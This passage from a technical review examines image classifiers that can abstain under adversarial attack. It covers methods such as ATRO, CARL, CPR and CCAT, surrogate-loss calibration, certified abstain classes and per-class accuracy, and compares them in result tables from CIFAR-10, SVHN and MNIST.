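At the best solution, the natural error equals the cap, because any unused allowance would permit a larger region. Extending the region must also remove the same amount of adversarial error per unit of added natural error at every edge. If one edge had a higher ratio than another, extending the first and pulling back the second could reduce adversarial error without increasing natural error. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since the problem is not convex and may have several local solutions.

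If the perturbed distributions are fixed, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a stronger rule, which the paper does not use. The rule ranks points by the ratio of the density of perturbed inputs that the classifier gets wrong to the density of clean inputs that it gets right, with each density weighted by class share. It abstains on the highest-ranked points first, continuing until the natural error reaches the cap. This gives the best abstain region of any shape, whether or not it touches the boundary.

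In the paper's worked example, two equally common classes follow exponential distributions, whose densities are highest at zero and fall steadily from there. Class 0 has rate 1.5 (mean 0.67) and class 1 has rate 0.5 (mean 2). The adversary changes the rates to 1.2 and 0.7, which brings the means closer together. Without an abstain option, the best boundary is at 1.10. The ratio falls steadily on either side of this boundary, so the best abstain region is an interval around it. The table, calculated from the paper's densities, compares ways to use a natural error of 0.5.

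| Abstain region | Natural error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.308 | 0.402 |
| 0.56 to 1.69 (optimal) | 0.500 | 0.229 |
| 0.55 to 1.65 (centred on the boundary) | 0.500 | 0.229 |
| 0.37 to 1.10 (left side only) | 0.500 | 0.247 |
| 1.10 to 3.30 (right side only) | 0.500 | 0.278 |

Here it matters that the region covers both sides of the boundary, but fine-tuning the two edges gains almost nothing.

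### Training a classifier and a rejection function together

When the distributions are unknown, a model has to learn the abstention region from examples. Kato and colleagues' method, ATRO (adversarial training with a rejection option), trains two functions at once. The sign of a score s(x) gives the class, y = 1 or y = −1, and the classifier abstains when a rejection function r(x) is zero or less. Training minimises the average worst-case loss over the training examples, with Chow's costs of 1 for a wrong answer, c for an abstention and 0 for a correct answer.

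A simpler design would abstain whenever the score is close to zero, so the abstain region would always be a band around the decision boundary. With a separate function for abstaining, the classifier can also abstain far from the boundary, for instance on inputs unlike any in the training data.

The loss jumps between three values and is flat everywhere else, so it gives a training algorithm no direction in which to improve. Kato and colleagues replace it with a surrogate, a smoother loss that is never below the original. Theirs is the maximum hinge loss of Cortes and colleagues (2016):

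max{ 1 + (α/2)(r(x) − y·s(x)), c(1 − β·r(x)), 0 }

where α and β are positive constants. If the classifier answers wrongly, r(x) is positive and y·s(x) is not, so the first term is at least 1. If it abstains, r(x) is at most zero and the second term is at least c.

For linear functions, the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Let s(x) = w·x and r(x) = θ·x, and let the adversary change each coordinate of x by up to ε. At worst, the attack raises r(x) − y·s(x) by ε‖θ − yw‖₁ and lowers r(x) by ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Training therefore remains a convex problem. For neural networks, nobody can compute the worst perturbation efficiently, so Kato and colleagues search for a strong one with repeated gradient steps.

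They also bound how far the average surrogate loss on the training examples can fall below its average on new data, but only for linear models. The attack's contribution to the bound grows with the attack budget and the number of coordinates, and shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. The bound does not cover the loss that the surrogate replaces.

The penalty c discourages abstaining on every input, because a classifier that does so has an average loss of c. But if the attack is so strong that every other classifier has an average loss above c, abstaining on every input is the optimal solution to the training problem.

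### Making "abstain" one of the classes

Laidlaw and Feizi train a single network for their own objective, natural error plus λ times adversarial error. Their method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), adds "abstain" to the network's list of classes, so that it learns both the classifier and the region. Let p_y be the probability that the network gives to the true class and p_a the probability that it gives to "abstain". One version of the training loss is

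−ln p_y(x) + λ · ( −ln( p_y(x̃) + p_a(x̃) ) )

where x is the clean input and x̃ is an attacked version of it. A second version replaces the bracket with the product of −ln p_y(x̃) and −ln p_a(x̃). In both, the attacked term is small if either the true class or "abstain" has a high probability. The full loss also penalises scores that change too steeply with the input.

The clean term discourages total abstention. With ten classes, a network that always puts 99% on "abstain" and spreads the rest evenly has a clean loss of 6.9 per input, compared with 2.3 for spreading its probability evenly over the ten real classes. But the attacked term encourages abstention. If a network has learned nothing about ten equally common classes, its best constant output under the first version makes "abstain" the most probable answer whenever λ exceeds 2/9 (calculated). The loss stops favoring abstention on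 every input only once the network can tell the classes apart.

Training also needs attacks that cause a wrong answer without triggering an abstention. Laidlaw and Feizi found that maximising the training loss directly often failed because its gradients stopped pointing towards successful attacks. They instead maximise the score of the best wrong class minus the larger of the scores for the true class and "abstain". A second attack starts by targeting only the true class and gradually includes "abstain". Networks trained against one of these attacks tended to be weak against the other, so training picks between them at random. The step size shrinks during the search because large steps can jump over a narrow gap between the correct-answer and abstain regions.

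### Whether the surrogate leads to the right classifier

A surrogate loss is calibrated if, for each input, bringing its expected value close to the minimum also brings the expected value of the original loss close to its own minimum. Without calibration, a classifier can reach the surrogate's minimum and still abstain on the wrong inputs.

Minimising the maximum hinge loss can make a classifier abstain too often, even without an adversary and however much data it is trained on. With c = 0.2, Chow's rule is to answer whenever the chance of error is below 20%. With α = β = 1, minimising the loss leads to an answer only when that chance is below 14%. Setting β to 1/(1 − 2c), which is 5/3 here, restores the 20% threshold (calculated).

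*Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* examines calibration under an ℓ2 attack for linear classifiers and inputs within distance 1 of the origin. It considers only surrogate losses that depend on the input through its position t along the classifier's direction, with the sign of t reversed for negative inputs. The classifier abstains when t lies between −h and h. The table gives the expected worst-case cost at different positions for an input that is positive with probability p, when c = 0.2 and h is larger than ε. The left half of the line mirrors the right.

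| Position t | Effect of the attack | Formula | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −h + ε to h − ε | None: the classifier abstains | c | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| h − ε to h + ε | Positives become abstentions, negatives become errors | pc + 1 − p | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Above h + ε | None: the classifier answers "positive" | 1 − p | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A calibrated surrogate's expected value must be lowest in the abstain zone of the first row when p is between one half and 1 − c, and lowest beyond h + ε when p is above 1 − c. It must never be lowest in the exposed strip between these two regions.

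The paper's main negative result is that no differentiable convex surrogate is calibrated. The reason follows from the table. As p rises past 1 − c, the surrogate's lowest point has to move from the abstain zone to the answer zone, so at p = 1 − c both zones contain a lowest point. Every point between two lowest points of a convex function is also a lowest point, so the surrogate is just as low in the exposed strip between the zones, although the true cost is 0.36 there and 0.20 in the zones.

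The other negative result concerns surrogates whose expected value is quasi-concave in t, meaning it never dips between two higher values. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama showed in 2020 that such surrogates can be calibrated for adversarial problems without an abstain option. This solution fails when abstaining is allowed, because a quasi-concave function is lowest at the ends of its range, but the expected value for an input equally likely to belong to either class must be lowest in the middle.

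The paper's necessary and sufficient condition for calibration appears to contain an error. It requires the lowest point to jump beyond h + ε as soon as p exceeds one half. At p = 0.6 and c = 0.2, the classifier would then answer at an expected cost of 0.40 when abstaining costs 0.20. The jump should come at p = 1 − c. Both negative results still hold, since the arguments above already use this corrected threshold.

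The correction matters more for the positive part of the paper, which proposes two non-convex surrogates and conjectures that both are calibrated. One approximates the steps of the original loss with smooth S-shaped curves and the other with straight ramps. Both shift the steps by at least ε to allow for the attack. The evidence is a set of plots used to check for a jump just above one half. At p = 0.54, abstaining has the lower expected loss, but in one plot the smooth surrogate is lowest at the far right.

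The two proposals give different results under the corrected condition (calculated). Between its ramps, the ramp surrogate is an exact multiple of the original loss, so it switches from abstaining to answering at p = 1 − c. It is calibrated if the ramps are short compared with the shift and the slab, at least for inputs far enough from the origin to clear the ramps. The smooth surrogate is never completely flat, and its switching point depends on the input's distance from the origin, so it cannot be exactly right for all inputs.

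Calibration alone is also not enough. It is defined for each input separately, but a linear classifier cannot give every input its best position independently. Training can also get stuck in a poor solution when the loss is non-convex. The paper tests its losses on synthetic points in a disc, where a straight line classifies about 98% correctly. With c = 0.2, the smooth loss without a shift, trained on clean data, produced classifiers that abstained on 53% of clean test points and were right on 46% of the points they answered. With a training budget of 0.2 and a shift of 0.1, the classifiers abstained on every point. These figures suggest that training failed, so the paper's lower losses for shifted surrogates are weak evidence of robustness.

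### An adversary who cannot choose the direction

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) avoid surrogates in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*. They work with the features of a trained network, which are the numbers it computes just before its final answer. A tiny change to an image can move these features a long way, so their model lets the adversary move them any distance, but only along a random line or within a random subspace of higher dimension. The true class stays the same.

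Every classifier that always answers and uses at least two labels has a class that is vulnerable to this adversary. For almost every input of that class, the adversary succeeds with a probability of at least nearly one half. This is because some class occupies at most half the volume of an enormous ball around the data, so moving an input of that class a random distance in a random direction changes its label about half the time or more. Bending the boundary to protect one class gives that class more of the space and so exposes another.

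A classifier that can abstain does not have to label the whole space. Balcan and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour rule that gives an input the class of its closest training example if that example is within a distance τ, and abstains otherwise. The adversary then succeeds only if the random line passes within τ of a training example from another class.

Suppose that example is at distance r and τ is half of r. A random line passes within τ of the example with probability 1/3 in two dimensions, 13% in three and 0.06% in ten (calculated). For m training examples with n features, the paper bounds the adversary's chance of success by roughly m(Cτ/r)^(n − 1), where C is a constant. If the adversary controls a subspace of k dimensions, the exponent falls to n − k and the bound weakens.

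This gap between classifiers with and without abstention is much larger than Tramèr's theorem allows, since under that theorem abstaining can at most double the perturbation budget a classifier withstands. The two results are compatible because Tramèr's conversion needs a limit on the perturbation's distance that it can halve, and Balcan and colleagues limit only the direction.

Their guarantee depends heavily on that restriction. An adversary who could choose the direction would move an input straight to a training example of another class and defeat the rule. The theorem extends to directions that are not uniformly random, but the error bound grows in proportion to how strongly the adversary's distribution can favour particular subspaces. Experiments are needed to determine whether attacks on real networks behave this way.

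The guarantee also covers only wrong answers. Because the adversary can move the features any distance, it can always place them more than τ from every training example and force an abstention. If each abstention incurs a fixed loss c, the adversary could force a loss of at least c on every input.

On clean inputs, the rule works well only if the classes form tight clusters. Balcan and colleagues assume that a limited number of balls of radius τ/2 cover almost all of each class, and that each ball contains enough of the data to receive a training example. Under these assumptions, the classifier rarely abstains on clean inputs. τ must therefore be large enough to cover the gaps between examples of the same class, but small compared with the distance to other classes.

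### Choosing the threshold from data

One way to set τ is to fix the highest acceptable abstention rate on clean inputs and find the matching distance. But the abstention rate can change abruptly with τ when many inputs are about equally far from their nearest examples. Balcan and colleagues instead minimise

adversarial error + c · (abstention rate on clean inputs)

where c is now the weight of a clean abstention. With c = 1/2, two extra percentage points of abstention are worth one percentage point less of adversarial error.

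Their method processes validation inputs in small batches. It keeps a weight for every possible threshold, draws a threshold at random according to these weights, and lowers the weights of thresholds that would have done badly on the batch. After T batches, a threshold drawn at random from those used so far has an expected objective close to the best possible, with a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/√T. Ordinary grid search has no such guarantee. The proof assumes small thresholds and a smooth data distribution whose density is positive and bounded. The method also needs the adversarial error at each threshold, so the quality of the choice depends on how accurately the attack is modeled.

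A two-dimensional example shows how the best threshold τ depends on the amount of data. Each class is spread evenly along a segment of length D, both segments lie on one line, and the distance r between them is much larger than D. As τ rises, the adversarial error grows roughly in proportion to τ/r, while the share of clean inputs without a close enough training example falls exponentially. With m training examples, the best threshold is on the order of D·ln(2πcrm/D)/m, so ten times as many examples reduce it almost tenfold. With fewer than about D/(2πcr) examples, the best threshold is zero and the classifier abstains on everything.

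## Measured costs in trained networks

In trained networks, as with the Gaussian classes, abstaining makes successful attacks rarer but also reduces the number of correct answers on clean inputs. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the penalty for abstaining, and results under different penalties cannot be compared directly. Most of the experiments below date from 2019 to 2023, and their benchmark scores are out of date. Their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 are around 50%, against the 71% that Frank cites for the same budget. It is therefore more informative to compare an abstaining network with a similar one that always answers. All budgets here are ℓ∞ unless stated otherwise.

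### Abstaining near the boundary

The simplest way to add an abstain option is to have an adversarially trained network abstain on every input within a fixed margin of its decision boundary. Laidlaw and Feizi tested this rule on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and compared it with CARL, their method for learning the abstain region during training. For both methods, abstaining counts as an error on a clean image but not on an attacked one. The table gives percentages of all test images, and the last column is the percentage for which an attack produced a wrong answer.

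| Network | Clean: correct | Clean: abstains | Clean: wrong | Attacked: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 77.1 | 0 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
| Margin of 4/255 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 29.2 |
| Margin of 8/255 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 11.7 |
| CARL, λ = 1/4 | 76.6 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 49.3 |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 64.4 | 34.3 | 1.3 | 28.2 |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 0.8 | 12.1 |

With a margin of 8/255, the network correctly answers 49.7% of clean images, close to the original network's robust accuracy of 49.1%. This is because the margin rule keeps an answer only if no change of up to 8/255 alters the label, and the correct answers it keeps are those the original network also got right under attack. A margin as wide as the attack budget therefore lowers standard accuracy to about the original robust accuracy.

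The narrower margin offers the better trade-off. It makes the network abstain on 30.1% of clean images, more than half of which the original network had misclassified (15.9 points, against 14.2 classified correctly). If each abstention counts as a fixed fraction of an error, this margin reduces the total loss on clean images alone whenever that fraction is below 0.53 (calculated). Doubling the margin loses another 13.2 points of correct answers and removes only 4.4 points of mistakes on clean images.

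CARL's advantage is modest on CIFAR-10. At λ = 1/2 it beats the 4/255 margin in every column except the abstention rate, but at λ = 1 its error under attack is slightly higher than that of the 8/255 margin. The comparison is biased towards the margin rule, because Laidlaw and Feizi tested CARL against six attacks and the margin rule against only one. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they report that CARL had less than half the adversarial error of the margin rule at the same natural error, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. CARL also needs less computation to run, since the margin rule must search around each input before giving an output.

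Most of the CARL networks also abstained on nearly all images of pure noise, which they had never seen in training. The exception was a network with a low weight on attacks, which abstained on 3.7% of clean images and none of the noise images.

Al Makdah and colleagues used a confidence threshold instead of a margin and scored abstentions by the same rule. They trained four networks on MNIST with different limits on how fast the output could change with the input. Each network abstained when its highest class probability fell below the threshold. The perturbation budget was again 0.3. As the threshold rose, the error on clean images rose to 100% and the error on attacked images fell to zero.

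This outcome was certain, since raising the threshold can only enlarge the abstain region. With no abstentions, the network with the loosest limit had the lowest clean error and the highest error under attack, and the network with the tightest limit had the reverse. The loosest network's abstain region covered a tenth of the input space at a threshold of 0.95, then expanded to all of it as the threshold approached 1. A small error in setting the threshold could therefore greatly change that network's behaviour. The tightest network's abstain region grew almost evenly as the threshold rose.

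### One network under four prices

Chen and colleagues implemented the margin rule as consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). For each input, the classifier briefly searches for a nearby point that it labels differently, and abstains if it finds one. They chose the search radius so that the classifier would abstain on about 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly. The resulting radius, about 1.4/255, is much smaller than the half-budget margin that is best for balanced Gaussian classes when abstaining under attack carries no penalty.

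The next table gives Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for small 20-layer networks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, and "confidence rule" means abstaining below a probability threshold. Chen and colleagues report accuracy only among the images a network answers, so the clean columns convert their figures to shares of all images. In the robust accuracies, an abstention counts as an error on a clean image but not on an attacked one.

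| Network | Clean: correct | Clean: abstains | Clean: wrong | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.8% | 0% | 15.2% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| With confidence rule | 78.8% | 13.0% | 8.2% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| With CPR | 80.5% | 9.6% | 9.9% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES | 82.1% | 0% | 17.9% | 48.7% | 15.2% |
| With confidence rule | 78.3% | 9.6% | 12.1% | 50.0% | 15.1% |
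| With CPR | 78.0% | 9.6% | 12.4% | 57.1% | 21.9% |

CPR lowers the adversarially trained network's share of correct answers on clean images by 4.3 points and raises its robust accuracy by 9.1 points. The confidence rule loses more correct answers and adds only 2.4 points of robust accuracy, because an attack can often produce a wrong answer with high confidence. ATRR, which trains a second output to correct the network's confidence, did no better, with a robust accuracy of 48.8%. Each robust accuracy comes from one training run and 1,000 test images, so its sampling error is about 1.6 points (calculated), well below the gain from CPR.

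But these gains were calculated without penalizing abstentions under attack. The table below shows the loss when they are penalized, using a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The "falling price" is the ramp price described earlier, decreasing linearly. Under the "full price", every abstention counts as an error. The full-price figures are minimums because each comes from the strongest single attack that tried to cause abstentions.

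| Data and training | No abstaining | CPR, free under attack | CPR, falling price | CPR, full price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 52.4% | 43.3% | 46.4% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 51.3% | 42.9% | 45.7% | 54.1% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 54.9% | 44.2% | 47.9% | 57.4% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 48.0% | 38.0% | 40.9% | 49.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 15.3% | 3.9% | 29.5% | 87.7% |
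| MNIST, TRADES | 10.7% | 4.2% | 29.2% | 99.6% |

An abstain option can't help when abstaining carries the full penalty, so the last column measures how much harm it does. On the two photograph datasets the harm is one to three points, and CPR still lowers the loss under the falling penalty. On MNIST, CPR looks excellent when abstaining carries no penalty, but it nearly triples the TRADES network's loss under the falling penalty and fails almost completely under the full penalty.

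The MNIST networks behave this way because their robustness ends abruptly. Without abstaining, both have a robust accuracy above 84% at a budget of 0.3 but zero at 0.4, so every image has a misclassified point within 0.4 of it. An adversary with a budget of 0.3 can therefore move any image to within 0.1 of such a point. Since 0.1 is the search radius on MNIST, a perfect search would find the point and trigger an abstention.

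The same arithmetic explains CPR's best result. At a budget of 0.4, larger than the one used in training, CPR raises robust accuracy from zero to 90.4% with adversarial training and to 86.7% with TRADES. To get a wrong answer past a perfect search, the adversary must move an image at least 0.1 farther than it takes to reach the nearest wrong label. That leaves only 0.3 for reaching the label, so robust accuracy should be at least what the network achieves at 0.3 without CPR, which is 84.7% with adversarial training and 89.3% with TRADES. The TRADES result is lower, so either the search misses some label changes or the test at 0.3 was too lenient.

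CPR also takes more computation. On CIFAR-10, its search needs ten forward and ten backward passes through the network per image, in addition to the two forward passes that produce and check the answer.

### A fixed price

Kato and colleagues assign the same cost c to every abstention, whether or not the input was attacked. They compare their method, ATRO, with adversarially trained classifiers that always answer, but only for simple kernel-based models on small data sets. The table gives average costs on two of these data sets under an attack of size 0.01. The paper calls this cost "error", but its figures are consistent only if each abstention adds c.

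| Data | Model | Clean cost | Clean: abstains | Attacked cost | Attacked: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | Always answers | 0.195 | 0% | 0.237 | 0% |
| australian | ATRO, c = 0.2 | 0.131 | 18.3% | 0.131 | 15.1% |
| australian | ATRO, c = 0.4 | 0.171 | 7.8% | 0.183 | 1.1% |
| diabetes | Always answers | 0.279 | 0% | 0.307 | 0% |
| diabetes | ATRO, c = 0.2 | 0.174 | 74.2% | 0.168 | 54.9% |
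| diabetes | ATRO, c = 0.4 | 0.279 | 0% | 0.308 | 0% |

On the first data set, abstaining lowers the loss with and without an attack. On the diabetes data, with a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, the classifier abstains on three quarters of clean inputs, and its loss is only slightly below the 0.2 it would incur by abstaining on everything. With a penalty of 0.4, it never abstains, so the option doesn't reduce its loss.

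These models were trained against changes of 0.001. When the attack grew to 0.1, every model on the first data set, with or without an abstain option, had a cost of 0.553 and never abstained. An abstain region does not protect against an attack strong enough to push inputs past it. Abstaining on every input would have had a lower cost, equal to the cost set for an abstention, which was between 0.2 and 0.4.

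For neural networks, Kato and colleagues compare ATRO with a network that can abstain but had no adversarial training, not with one that always answers. They use a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (airplanes against everything else) with c = 0.3. At a budget of 4/255, ATRO lowered the error from 26.7% to 11.3%, while the clean error hardly changed (3.8% and 4.0%). At 8/255, it lowered the error from 32.7% to 16.7%.

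Most of this improvement must come from adversarial training rather than abstention, because ATRO abstained on 2.6% of the attacked images at the smaller budget, less often than the other network. The two-class task is also a weak test. If the test set keeps its usual proportions, a tenth of the images show airplanes, so a classifier that always answers "not an airplane" has an error of 10% under any attack, lower than ATRO's at either budget.

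Kato and colleagues also applied adversarial training to SelectiveNet, a network designed to answer a chosen share of inputs instead of penalizing each abstention. Adversarial training lowered the error at 4/255 from 55.5% to 29.5%, but raised the clean error from 3.3% to 8.0%. The two networks abstained on similar shares of clean images, 22.8% and 20.8%, so the drawback of adversarial training here was more mistakes rather than more abstentions.

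### How weak tests hide the cost

A measured robust accuracy is only an upper estimate, since a better attack may find errors that the first one missed. Abstaining makes this worse, because a successful attack must cause a wrong answer and also keep the classifier from abstaining. An attack designed without the abstain option in mind often ends in an abstention, making the classifier appear robust.

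Chen and colleagues tested each method with attacks aimed at its own rejection rule. Some attacks searched for small changes that cause an abstention, and others for larger changes that make the classifier accept a wrong answer. An image counted as robust only if every attack failed. CPR's measured robust accuracy was 1.5 to 8.2 percentage points higher under a standard set of attacks that ignores the rejection rule than under the best attack aimed at the rule (calculated). Laidlaw and Feizi found a similar gap. For CARL with λ = 1/2, one of their attacks produced wrong answers on 18.5% of images, and all six together did so on 28.2%.

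The largest correction concerned CCAT, which trains a network to have low confidence on attacked images and abstains when confidence is low. Chen and colleagues trained CCAT networks and tested them with both the attack from the original CCAT paper and a stronger one. The table compares the robust accuracy of these networks, which are not penalized for abstaining under attack, with that of an adversarially trained network that always answers.

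| Data and budget | CCAT, original attack | CCAT, stronger attack | Always answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% | 10.8% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% | 45.1% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% | 0% |

CCAT appears to beat the ordinary network in five of the six rows under the original attack, but it has a clear advantage only in the last row under the stronger one. These figures assign no loss to abstentions under attack. If an abstention counts as an error for perturbations of up to a twentieth of the budget, CCAT's loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rises from 72% to 100%.

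Tramèr's audit compares a detector's claim with the best ordinary classifiers at half its budget. It can flag inflated claims without a new attack, but only if they imply an ordinary classifier better than the current best, so a false claim can still pass. CCAT's 38.2% on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 would imply an ordinary classifier with 38.2% at 8/255. The network in the last column already exceeds that, so CCAT's claim would have passed the audit, yet the stronger attack reduced the figure to 8.8%.

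### Proving "correct or abstain"

A mathematical proof of robustness does not depend on attacks. In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) add an abstain class to a network and train the network so that a computation can often prove that no allowed change to an image leads to a wrong class.

The network scores each class and "abstain", then outputs the highest-scoring option. An image is safe if, at every point within the budget, the true class or "abstain" scores higher than every wrong class. Which of the two does so can vary from point to point.

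No computer can check every point, so the proof uses bounds. Interval bound propagation starts from the range of values each pixel can take under attack. It then calculates the range of every number in the first layer, uses those ranges to find the ranges in the second layer, and continues to the final scores. The method treats the numbers in a layer as if they could vary independently, which makes the ranges wider than necessary. It may therefore fail to certify a safe image, but it never certifies an unsafe one.

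A small example shows what the abstain score adds. Suppose the last layer depends on one number u, which an attack can move anywhere between −1 and 1. The true class has score 2u, "abstain" has score −2u, and a wrong class has a constant score of −0.5. Near u = 1 the network answers correctly, and near u = −1 it abstains. Neither score stays above −0.5 over the whole range, since each drops to −2 at one end. But their average is always zero, and the larger of two numbers is never below their average, so at least one score always exceeds −0.5 and the attack can't make the network choose the wrong class. In general, it is enough for some weighted average of the two scores to stay above the score of each wrong class.

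According to Chen and colleagues, the abstain class improved certified robustness most at large budgets.

Randomised smoothing, another method of certification, adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the classifier's most common answer. It abstains when that answer isn't common enough to certify. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothing to protect private data, counts these abstentions separately in its certified results, because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. When it tests privacy attacks, it makes the classifier always answer. Otherwise an attack could fail merely because the classifier abstained, and the defence would appear more protective than it is. Tests of misclassification can overstate robustness in the same way if abstaining under attack is not penalised.

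### Abstain classes that go unused

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) extends the certified method to several abstain classes. The paper reports a better trade-off between standard and verified robust accuracy than earlier methods for various numbers of abstain classes.

More than one abstain class could help because of the geometry of the last layer. The final scores are usually linear functions of that layer's features, so the region where one abstain score is highest is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose three classes lie in order along one feature. Protecting the boundaries on both sides of the middle class takes two separate abstain regions. A single convex region that covered both boundaries would also cover the middle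 class, whereas two abstain classes can cover one boundary each.

Baharlouei and colleagues found that simply adding abstain classes can lead to "model degeneracy", so they add a penalty and a training method that encourage the network to use all of them. A likely cause is that the guarantee requires only one abstain score to exceed the score of each wrong class, so training tends to raise the abstain score that is already highest and does little to develop the others.

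Even a single abstain class can go almost unused. Chen and colleagues trained networks with the method of Sheikholeslami and colleagues, but used attacks in place of certified bounds. On CIFAR-10, the network abstained on only 2.1% of clean images, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 46.7%, slightly below the 47.6% of ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST and SVHN, it abstained on no clean images. Its loss was also the same under every abstention penalty they tried. The attacks therefore found no image that a change within the budget could turn into an abstention but not into a wrong answer.

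The training loss may explain this. It has three parts, and two of them, one for clean images and one for attacked images, reward only the true class and so push the abstain score down. The third accepts either the true class or "abstain" and counts only the smaller loss, so it does nothing to raise the abstain score when the true class already has the smaller loss. The retrained networks show that a network with an abstain output won't necessarily learn to use it, but they don't show how the certified originals behave, because Chen and colleagues also changed the weights on the three parts of the loss.

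### Accuracy by class under adversarial training

In the three-class Gaussian model, the classifier with the lowest robust risk may never predict the middle class. The nearest evidence from real networks is accuracy by class, which is very uneven after adversarial training. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, where all ten classes are equally common. Its standard accuracy was 93% on automobiles and 65% on cats, and its robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 was 67% on automobiles and 17% on cats. They report that ordinary training on clean images doesn't produce such a disparity.

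The network still labels most clean cats correctly, whereas the Gaussian classifier that ignores its middle class gets that entire class wrong. A robust accuracy of 17% also means that, for about one cat image in six, the attack found no perturbation within the budget that changed the label from "cat". The decision region for cats is therefore large enough to protect some of them, unlike the slabs in the Gaussian model that are narrow enough to be worth removing.

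Xu and colleagues explain the disparity by a difference in difficulty, using two Gaussian classes with unequal spread. Suppose two equally common classes have means at −1 and 1, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the classifier uses a single threshold. Without an adversary, the best threshold misclassifies 11% of the narrow class and 35% of the wide one. With ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5, the best robust threshold changes these clean errors to 5% and 44% (calculated). The harder class loses accuracy and the easier one gains even though there is no middle class, so the disparity does not show that cats lie between other classes.

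A middle class that the classifier still predicts would also have lower accuracy than its neighbours. For three equally common Gaussian classes with means at −3, 0 and 3 and variance one, the robust optimum at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 still predicts all three. The middle class has a standard accuracy of 87% and a robust accuracy of 68%, against 93% and 84% for the outer classes (calculated). Its error rate is exactly twice theirs, with and without an attack, because it has a boundary on both sides. Low accuracy for one class could therefore reflect a middle position, a wider spread, or both.

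The 2025 and 2026 papers on long-tailed training described earlier don't settle the matter either, because they attribute poor accuracy to the rarity of a class, regardless of its position. On a line, the middle class has to be separated from both neighbours along the same direction. CIFAR-10's classes, by contrast, have no natural order, and its images vary in thousands of dimensions, so a network can separate cats from dogs by one set of features and cats from deer by another.

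A direct test would need a class that clearly lies between two others, such as neutral product reviews, and a series of networks trained with increasing perturbation budgets or a decreasing share of that class. If the Gaussian result carries over, the networks will abruptly stop predicting the middle class on clean inputs at some point in the series. A steady decline in those predictions would suggest differences in difficulty instead, although gradual training could also hide a jump by leaving the network in a solution that is no longer optimal.
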